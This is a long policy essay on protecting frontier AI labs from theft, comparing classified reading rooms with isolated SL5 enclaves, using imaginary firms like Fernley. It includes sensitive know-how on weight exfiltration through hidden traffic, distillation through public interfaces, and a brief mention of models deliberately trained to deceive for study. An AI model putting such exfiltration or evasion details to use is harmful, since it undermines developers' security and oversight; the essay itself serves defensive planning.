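Secure government buildings have the same problem. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recall that in 1945 the Soviet Union gave the US embassy in Moscow a carved wooden seal with a listening device inside. American officials found the device in 1952. A SCIF's rules make a planted device much less likely, but they depend on someone questioning every new object, including gifts.

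### Ideas leave in people's heads

Stolen ideas can be worth more than stolen weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of training a model on people's ratings of its answers, which made chatbots much more useful. A rival that had learned this method before publication could have improved every model it trained afterwards, even though it wouldn't have gained a model to run.

Their 20 experts consistently named recruitment and other human spying as the highest-priority threat. An enclave can forbid phones, but people still remember what they learned inside. Researchers like to discuss their work, and a well-prepared stranger at a conference may get an answer without offering a bribe. Former employees may not realise that something they remember is a secret.

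The Google trade-secrets case shows what an enclave could still do. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe an employee of a large technology company (Google) who uploaded proprietary technical information and left to start a company. Prosecutors said the engineer had taken more than 1,000 files about the chips and software in Google's AI data centres. In January 2026 a federal jury convicted the engineer of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets.

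An enclave for weights alone would probably have made no difference, because these files weren't model weights. An enclave that also held methods would have kept the files on a network with no route to a personal account. The engineer could still have remembered the main design choices, but not the contents of 1,000 files. Without that detail, a rival trying to copy a complicated training system might take a year longer to catch up with Fernley, but the enclave would not protect Fernley's lead if the secret were a simple idea.

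Fernley can reduce the damage more cheaply by telling fewer people about each new method. Suppose a foreign service has a 1 in 2,000 chance of recruiting any given researcher in a year. If all 1,000 researchers can read about a method, the service has a 39% chance of recruiting at least one of them that year. If only 50 can, the chance is 2.5%. Fernley is still just as likely to have a spy among its researchers, but the spy can give away only what one group knows.

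This is the main reason the table rates hardening and an enclave almost equally against a recruited researcher. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call such divisions compartments. They treat them as the central principle for protecting ideas and recommend an informal version from their second level up. Fernley can do this without new walls, but it has to accept that some researchers won't hear about work that would have helped them. At the top level, nobody can belong to more than one of the most sensitive groups, and staff may face travel bans or have to live on site.

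OpenAI reportedly kept most of its code in one shared store without such divisions. According to five people familiar with the company, cited in AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), anybody with access could see the details of many projects unrelated to their own work. The store was so large and confusing that it may once have deterred thieves, but AI agents can now search it. OpenAI answered that much of its most sensitive work is in separate stores with strict access controls, and that the shared one holds neither all of its code nor any model weights.

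AI tools can also get around the barriers between a company's teams. According to a court filing cited in the same report, the engineer charged over the recording device used OpenAI's internal AI tool to find out which officials were likely to meet Saudi ministers. If Fernley gives an assistant access to every document, anyone who can question it may be able to learn what the documents contain. An isolated network keeps the answers inside the building, but one team could still use the assistant to learn another team's method. Fernley has to limit what the assistant can read for each user.

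An idea also needs to stay secret only while it is valuable. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that, from 2012 to 2023, better methods halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. Within a year or two, some of Fernley's discoveries will therefore be out of date, or a rival will have found them independently. An enclave that delays the leak of such a discovery by a year could preserve most of its value.

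### Models that serve the public

An enclave can't fully protect the weights of a model that customers use. A computer that holds the weights has to receive questions from the internet and send something back, even if both pass through several other machines. Under RAND's SL5 benchmark, weights stay on a completely isolated network "except for production use", and RAND called for more research on how a company could serve customers and still meet SL5.

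The limit on outgoing data makes it impractical to run the public model inside the enclave and pass questions and answers through its guarded connection. Answering a million customers at once, at 50 tokens a second each and four bytes a token, would take 1.6 gigabits per second. A connection that fast would let a thief send out Fernley's 2-terabyte model in less than three hours, or in 12 days by hiding it in 1% of the traffic.

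Fernley could check that the answers are ordinary text, which is much better than no protection. But it would then rely on software to detect the theft, and the advantage of the slow connection was that it didn't have to. RAND suggested a device that would hold the weights and allow only a narrow set of operations, which might eventually solve this problem.

For now, an enclave fully protects only models, or versions of models, that the company doesn't serve from anywhere else. If Fernley trains a model in its enclave and releases it three months later, the enclave fully protects the weights for those three months. After that, a thief can ignore the enclave and attack the servers that run the model for customers. Those servers might reach SL4, so the theft could still be hard, but the $8.5 billion enclave doesn't make it any harder.

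The enclave protects more if the public model is weaker than the one inside. Fernley could keep its largest model for its own research and sell a smaller one trained from it. A thief who copied the smaller model would get a good product, but not Fernley's best. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that weights can reveal some of the techniques used to create them, so the thief might also work out some of Fernley's methods.

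In the first two rows of the table, the enclave's "prevented" therefore covers only the model under development and anything Fernley never sells. For the model Fernley sells, the hardening column applies, even if Fernley has built an enclave.

### Imitation through the public interface

Distillation, or training a model on another model's answers, doesn't require stealing the weights. In a joint advisory in September 2026, the NSA, CISA and the FBI accused six companies based in China of distilling American models: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies said the six had extracted billions of tokens in millions of exchanges since late 2024.

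Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. By early September, the agencies were reporting that Moonshot had taken a significant amount of data from it to train its Kimi K3 model. Even an enclave that protected Fable's weights perfectly would not have prevented this, because Anthropic was selling the model's answers.

Some of the advisory's details need caution. It lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic didn't release that model until the end of September 2025. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* notes that the agencies said the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns, but didn't say it directed them. A Chinese embassy spokesman called the allegations an attack on China's AI development, and none of the six companies responded to requests for comment. The general accusation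 is more credible than any one date because OpenAI and Anthropic had already made similar complaints, as Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported in April.

An imitation is less valuable than the original file. The imitator still needs its own model and the computers to train it, and the result may copy some abilities better than others. But it may be good enough. According to Axios, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said that distillation lets foreign companies release models that seem to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, and that it can also strip out safeguards.

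An enclave prevents imitation only if the company keeps the model inside and sells no access to it. Hardening can slow imitation. RAND's SL3 benchmark includes blocking suspicious requests and limiting how many each account can make. But a limit on each account is weak against an organised campaign. Lawfare mentions an attack on Google's Gemini with 100,000 queries, and quotes a White House memo describing campaigns with tens of thousands of accounts. If someone spread 100,000 queries over 20,000 accounts, each account would send only five, and none would look unusual by itself.

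The agencies therefore recommend that companies compare activity across models, cloud services and resellers. They also recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected imitators, to make the data less useful for training. The Next Web objects that a wrongly suspected customer would get worse answers without knowing it.

Imitators are rare among a large company's customers, which strengthens that objection. Suppose Fernley has a million accounts, of which 1,000 belong to imitators, and its detector catches 95% of the imitators but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Fernley would then alter the answers for 950 imitators and 9,990 honest customers. A customer who relied on an altered answer about a drug dose could be seriously harmed. Fernley would need a much more accurate detector, or some further check on the flagged accounts, before it could responsibly use this defence.

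A reading room adds little protection against imitation. The September advisory was public, and the evidence that companies most need to compare is in their own usage records. Fernley might learn who is behind a set of accounts sooner from a classified briefing than from a public warning, but it would still need a reason for closing those accounts that it could give to staff without clearances.

### Suppliers and investors

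A reading room could help most against tampered components. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that experts considered attacks through shared software feasible even for amateurs, but hardware tampering much harder for them. Fernley's enclave can test and sign every piece of software before it runs beside the weights. For hardware, it has to rely heavily on inspecting samples, which can easily miss a few altered chips. An intelligence agency that knew which shipment to suspect could tell Fernley to reject all of it.

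If nobody warns Fernley and the altered chips are installed, the enclave still limits the damage. Its slow connection slows a hidden function that tries to send out the weights, just as it slows any other theft. It doesn't stop a function that corrupts a training run, because that function doesn't need to send anything out. Hardened security without isolation has the worst outcome, because an altered chip in an ordinary data centre may have a faster way to get data out.

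A foreign investor that at first appears harmless can get past all of these technical measures by using its financial or legal power to demand access. RAND calls this an organizational leverage attack. If Fernley's board agrees to let a shareholder's engineers study the model, the guards will let them in.

The reading room has an unexpected advantage here because it is the only one of the three cases in which the government has to examine Fernley's owners, but that review protects only the classified reports. RAND adds investor vetting at SL4, and an enclave built to SL5 would include it too. However, a company that vets its own investors has a financial incentive to approve the wealthiest ones. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also warn of front companies that propose an investment or a takeover to learn about the technology, so Fernley should confirm who an investor is before it explains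 how anything works.

### Knowing about a threat doesn't stop it

A warning can fail at several steps before it makes a server safer. Suppose American agencies know about 30% of the serious operations against Fernley and brief the company in time in 70% of those cases. Suppose also that 80% of those briefings are specific enough to act on, and that Fernley's repair then works 80% of the time. The room would help to stop about 13% of the operations. These percentages are guesses, but the result stays low even if each later step usually succeeds. If the agencies knew about 50% of the operations, the room would help to stop 22%.

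One in eight is still a good return on $3.6 million if the company can act. A hardened company can, because it already has an accurate list of its systems, engineers who can change them quickly and records to search for intruders. A company with weak security may learn that a state is after its code but have no practical way to find out who has been reading it. The same briefing is therefore worth more to Fernley if its systems are already hardened, even though it then needs the briefing less.

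The reported warnings at OpenAI show that a company can know about a danger and leave much of it in place. AsiaOne's five sources said that employees had raised security concerns since before ChatGPT launched in late 2022 and had taken them to top executives and the board. The employees could see without classified intelligence that too many people could read the code. Some came to believe that management cared more about keeping up with its competitors.

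OpenAI disputes that it neglects security. It told reporters that it invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and states, and that its recent actions show the programme is working. Former employees may also remember the warnings that management ignored better than the ones it followed. But if their account is broadly right, OpenAI lacked people with the time and authority to make repairs. One source said that in August 2026, before anyone found the recording device, an executive reassigned a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to improve its security infrastructure.

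## Choosing a design and setting the order of work

A company should decide on a reading room and an enclave separately, because neither can replace the other. A reading room makes sense if an agency has useful warnings to give and the company's engineers can act on them. An enclave makes sense if the company has a secret that a state would spend heavily to steal, and can use that secret without an internet connection.

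### Five questions, in order

1. Which asset matters most? If it is a model's weights, a small site may be enough. If it is a method, the people who know the method have to work inside too. A company whose best model is no better than one anybody can download has little for an enclave to protect.
2. Which attacker must the company withstand? Criminals and industrial spies call for SL3, and most state operations call for SL4. Only a state's top-priority operations justify an enclave at SL5. A company that expects only criminals needs neither design, since classified briefings are mostly about states.
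3. Must the model serve the public? If so, an enclave fully protects it only until its release. Researchers have even extracted parts of an OpenAI model just by sending it queries, as AI Frontiers reported.
4. How many people need access? Forty can work in an enclave without slowing the rest of the company much. If the answer is 1,000, the company should go back to the start and look for a smaller asset to protect.
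5. How soon? If the asset will exist before an enclave can open, the company needs temporary protection or has to delay the model.

The order of the questions matters because answering an early one can make later ones unnecessary. A company that first asks how soon it can build may spend billions protecting a model it is about to release commercially.

The table applies the questions to three imaginary developers. Fernley is the large company from the earlier examples, and the other two are new.

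| | Brackley | Fernley | Harrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business | 60 staff, foreign investors, no government contract | 1,000 researchers, sells to the public | 300 researchers, and an unreleased model that does much of their work |
| Main asset | A training method | Its next model | The unreleased model and the methods behind it |
| Attacker | Criminals and industrial spies | States, in most of their operations | A state's top-priority operation |
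| Serves the public? | Yes | Yes | No |
| People who need access | 25 | 40 | 40 for the weights, 300 for the methods |
| How soon? | Now | Within months | Now |
| Answer | Neither | Reading room, with SL4 security | Both |

### Brackley: neither

Brackley has revenue of $10 million a year, and a foreign fund owns a quarter of the company and has a board seat. To open a reading room, Brackley would need a government sponsor and probably a security control agreement for the fund, and it would spend about 7% of its revenue on the room. In return, it would learn about foreign spies, who are probably more interested in other targets.

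Brackley should first secure its ordinary systems to SL2 and then SL3. RAND warned in its 2025 governance report that overly strict security requirements could create barriers for small firms, and a company like Brackley might never recover the cost. It can get warnings through unclassified channels instead. CSET's *Beyond Corporate Promises* discusses a shared point of contact between AI companies and national security agencies, and IAPS's *After Mythos* proposes that the NSA extend its existing industry partnerships to frontier developers, which could choose to receive help detecting threats.

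Brackley should keep its options open by refusing to give foreign investors vetoes or rights to technical information in its next funding round. Refusing would cost little, while buying those rights back before a clearance could be expensive. Brackley should ask the five questions again if an agency offers it classified work or if its method becomes good enough for a frontier company to want.

### Fernley: a reading room

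States want Fernley's models, so Fernley has a better case for classified briefings. But an enclave around its training cluster would add about $8.5 billion to its costs and would fully protect each model only in the few months before its release.

Fernley probably has cheaper problems to fix first. *Closing the AI Security Gap* lists several lapses at Anthropic in spring 2026. An unauthorized group used a contractor's access to reach the Mythos Preview model on the day its limited release began. The company had also accidentally exposed the source code of its Claude Code application. Tighter control of contractors and a check before publishing might have prevented both lapses, and neither measure requires a shielded building.

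The same article recommends starting with models that a company uses only internally, an approach it calls differential security. Internal models that are riskier than the company's best public one would get stronger protection by default, at least enough to stop the attackers that SL4 is meant for. These include versions without safeguards, which would save a thief the work of removing them, and versions that researchers have deliberately trained to cheat or deceive to study that behaviour.

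This suits Fernley because only a few people use these models, and none of them are customers. Fernley first needs a complete inventory of the models, since somebody may have made a dangerous version for a single experiment and never sent it for testing. Meanwhile, its security team can apply for the facility clearance and travel to a government site for briefings until the reading room opens.

### Harrow: both

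Harrow's unreleased model designs and runs most of the company's experiments. A state that stole it would gain the research capacity of a large staff as well as a product, so Harrow has to expect a top-priority operation to steal it. The model has no customers, and at most 340 people need access to it or its methods. These facts all favour an enclave.

Harrow also needs a reading room, mainly for warnings about tampered chips. If it can't find a sponsor, or a foreign owner makes a clearance impractical, it should still build a private enclave. This is the only case where a company should have an enclave without a reading room.

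Because the model already exists, Harrow should start by deleting spare copies of the weights and limiting direct access to 40 people. It should then move the model to the smallest isolated site that can run it and begin work on the full enclave. IAPS wants government agencies and industry to test such a site together in a small pilot, similar to the prototypes Nevo proposed. A site with 2,500 accelerators might cost about $200 million extra over five years, but it would run far fewer copies of the model than Harrow wants. Harrow would therefore have to accept slower research or leave some copies on less secure servers.

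### Three ways to time the work

The cheapest strategy is to open a reading room and harden ordinary systems without classifying anything. It protects public models as well as secret ones, and most of the work remains useful if the company builds an enclave later. But a company that suddenly needs SL5 would only then start on the building and special chips, which take years. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* (2025) contrasts those years with AI progress "measured in months".

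The SL5 Task Force prefers that a company prepare the slow parts in advance, so that it can activate an enclave within six months of deciding to. Nevo argues that keeping this option open doesn't by itself slow AI progress. But the option costs about half as much as using the enclave for five years. The middle budget for a one-gigawatt site is $8.5 billion over five years. The building and hardware account for $4.4 billion of that, and the company has to buy most of them before it can activate the enclave quickly.

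The six-month target is also feasible only for a private enclave. A company that wanted a legally classified enclave would miss the target even if the building were ready, because Top Secret clearances take about eight months and the company couldn't get them in advance.

The last strategy, building at once, gives the earliest protection, but the company would have to guess how the draft SL5 standard will turn out. Harrow should accept that risk, since every month of delay leaves its model exposed. Fernley would do better to harden its systems now and prepare only the cheapest long-lead items, such as a site with enough power and a request to its chip supplier for better security features.

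### Does the schedule leave enough time?

The schedule is probably too late for the company furthest ahead. Even the Task Force's draft of March 2026 cited predictions that left little margin for its target of 2028 or 2029. Thiergart and colleagues noted that OpenAI expected automated researchers by 2028, and quoted Anthropic's chief executive as suggesting that AI might be only one or two years from building its own successor without help.

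Newer evidence points to an earlier date. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining research at Anthropic and estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI and found no obvious bottleneck over the next year.

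The estimate is uncertain. Lorica reports a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and 1.4 times when models from other companies are included. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, which are easier for AI than open-ended research.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who read the evidence as showing that Anthropic had crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration". On 10 November Anthropic said in an amended stock-market filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, though it based this on what it expected from future models.

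Mowshowitz also cites an extrapolation by the writer Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and plausibly does nearly all of it by the end of that year. Assuming activation takes six months, the enclave would open in mid-2028 if the tools for SL5 are ready at the start of that year, or in mid-2030 if they are ready only at the end of 2029. A model that could do nearly all of the research would then spend between six months and two and a half years outside the enclave.

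Todd's dates come from extending a curve, and research at one company may not predict the rest of the industry. Progress could easily slow down. But if a company like Harrow prepares two years too late, it may lose the model, which is much worse than paying for an expensive building two years before it needs one.

AI may speed up some of the security work too, such as finding and repairing software flaws. It will probably do less for construction, chip manufacturing and background checks, which are the slow parts of the schedule. Companies should therefore plan for a period when they have a model that needs SL5 but the only place to put it is a small isolated site.

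### When to move up or down

A company needs to decide in advance what would make it change its plan, because the signs may be hard to interpret when they appear. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the abilities most relevant to automating research are getting harder to measure.

Anthropic's early-warning threshold shows how this could cause delay. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low but thought the models had plausibly crossed the threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, almost four months later. If a company waited that long to activate an enclave, it would lose almost two-thirds of a six-month preparation period.

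METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic report in May for overlooking how much AI could accelerate research before automating all of it. A trigger tied to full automation would have the same weakness, so the triggers below use earlier signs. Their exact levels are judgments.

| Step | Take it when | Reverse it when |
|---|---|---|
| Open a reading room | An agency promises briefings in writing and the company can change its systems within days | A year of briefings has changed nothing |
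| Prepare an enclave | AI makes research 1.5 times as fast, or outside evaluators can't rule that out | Anyone can download a model as good as the company's best |
| Activate an enclave | The company expects AI to lead most of its research within a year, or an agency warns of a top-priority attack | The company releases its best model and has no stronger one in training |

Anthropic had reached the level for preparing an enclave by autumn 2026. Mowshowitz notes that the company estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5. If Anthropic accepted Todd's extrapolation, it would also have reached the level for activating an enclave, although no finished SL5 site was available.

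One of these signs should be enough to move up, because the company can later reverse the move. Moving down should require the agreement of the board and an outside evaluator, since a company that needs revenue will be tempted to decide that its model is safe to move.

Individual models can leave the enclave sooner. IAPS estimated that China's AI industry was seven to eight months behind the American frontier, and one of Reuters' sources later put the gap at only about 90 days. A year-old model may therefore no longer be worth protecting at SL5, and moving it out would free space for its successor.

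### Would an enclave reduce outside oversight?

An enclave makes a company harder to audit, because the people who keep spies out can also keep auditors out. Secrecy already limits oversight even without an enclave. Anthropic let METR see a great deal of internal data, but *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other developers.

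Governments can also cite security as a reason to restrict access. Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) describes a reported request that the two companies hold back models from British testers while the White House made sure US systems were secure. The delay may have been sensible, but it would also have denied the companies and the public a second opinion.

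Supporters of enclaves can reply that inspectors could work inside them. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes independent examiners within AI companies, modelled on federal oversight of large banks and nuclear plants. In an enclave, these examiners could have the full access to weights that Volkov and colleagues wanted for auditors.

The examiners would also have to be independent of the government. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the Commerce Department's AI safety centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office. An examiner in that position might hesitate to publish a finding that embarrassed the president. Before it builds anything, a company should give examiners a written right to publish their conclusions with only technical secrets removed. That right is much easier to grant at a private enclave, where the examiners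 don't need government clearances.

### Would it concentrate power?

An enclave could give a few executives and officials control of the most capable models. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that the Trump administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. If the government also owned the enclave's building, it could cut off the developer's access to its own models as well as the customers' access.

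Secret rules make this worse. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that the White House's framework for reviewing models was unpublished and that open-source developers had largely been left out of the preview. A secret standard for enclaves would also favor incumbents, since a small company can't prepare for requirements it hasn't seen.

The usual reply is that weak security doesn't give power to the public. A stolen model goes to a foreign state or a criminal group, and neither answers to American voters. That is a good reason to protect the weights, but it doesn't justify secrecy about who uses the model and for what, because a company can publish its access rules without exposing its weights.

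An enclave could also limit misuse by the people in charge. After Edward Snowden's leaks, the NSA began to require two authorized people to approve sensitive actions, according to AI Frontiers. If Harrow applied the same rule to its chief executive and gave the examiners its usage records, no single person could secretly use the model. The danger of concentrated power is greatest at a site that the government owns and classifies, because officials could control both the model and the evidence of how they used it.

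### Would it speed up a race?

A fortified data centre could convince China that the United States was preparing to use AI for military advantage, and prompt a larger Chinese programme. Richards and Arrington (2026) argue in *When Intelligence Becomes a Strategic Asset* that people already view advanced AI as a strategic national asset rather than as commercial software. An enclave would be visible evidence of that view. It might also encourage American companies to take more risks, because they would no longer worry that a rival could steal the results.

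Better security can also slow a race. Harrow can take time for safety tests if it knows its lead is secure, but it gains little by pausing if a competitor can copy its weights next week. Theft also lets the competitor catch up at once, which pushes both to go faster.

Nobody has built an enclave for a frontier company's own training runs, so there is no good evidence about which effect would be larger. The benefit depends on whether the company uses its lead to work on safety. An enclave would be easier to justify if the company publicly promised to stop at certain dangerous abilities until outsiders had tested them. Quietly raising a private site to a higher standard is also less provocative than publicly opening a government complex.

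### A reading room for show

A company could use a reading room to look secure without becoming so. Its executives could tell officials that it had staff with clearances and regular intelligence briefings while thousands of employees still had access to the code. OpenAI's *A Blueprint for a Federal Framework* is right that no private company can replicate classified intelligence, but having that intelligence doesn't by itself fix a company's security weaknesses.

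A reading room is most likely to be just for show if the government treats it as proof that the company has done enough. In *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue that the government should treat the security of frontier developers as its own national security responsibility instead of leaving it to private business decisions. An agency that took this responsibility seriously would make further briefings depend on which security weaknesses the company had fixed.

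Plain admissions of weakness are more useful than a room outsiders can't see. Faisal recounts that Anthropic said in its August 2026 risk report that its safeguards didn't cover state hackers using chains of unknown software flaws. The company later disputed a poor rating from RAND because RAND had no access to its internal systems. Giving an outside reviewer that access and letting the reviewer publish the rating would address that objection.

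### How an outsider could judge each design

An outsider can't read the classified reports or walk around the enclave, but a company could publish most of the following without helping a thief.

A reading room is probably working if:

- the company reports how many briefings led to a change in its defences, and how long the changes took
- a government inspector general confirms that the briefings took place
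- reviewers with internal access find that the company's ordinary security is improving.

An enclave is probably working if:

- government or independent hackers attack it every few months, and the company publishes how long it took to fix what they found
- somebody outside the company approves the site
- the company states when each protected model finished training, when it entered the enclave and whether any copy remains elsewhere
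- independent examiners work inside and have publicly disagreed with the company at least once.
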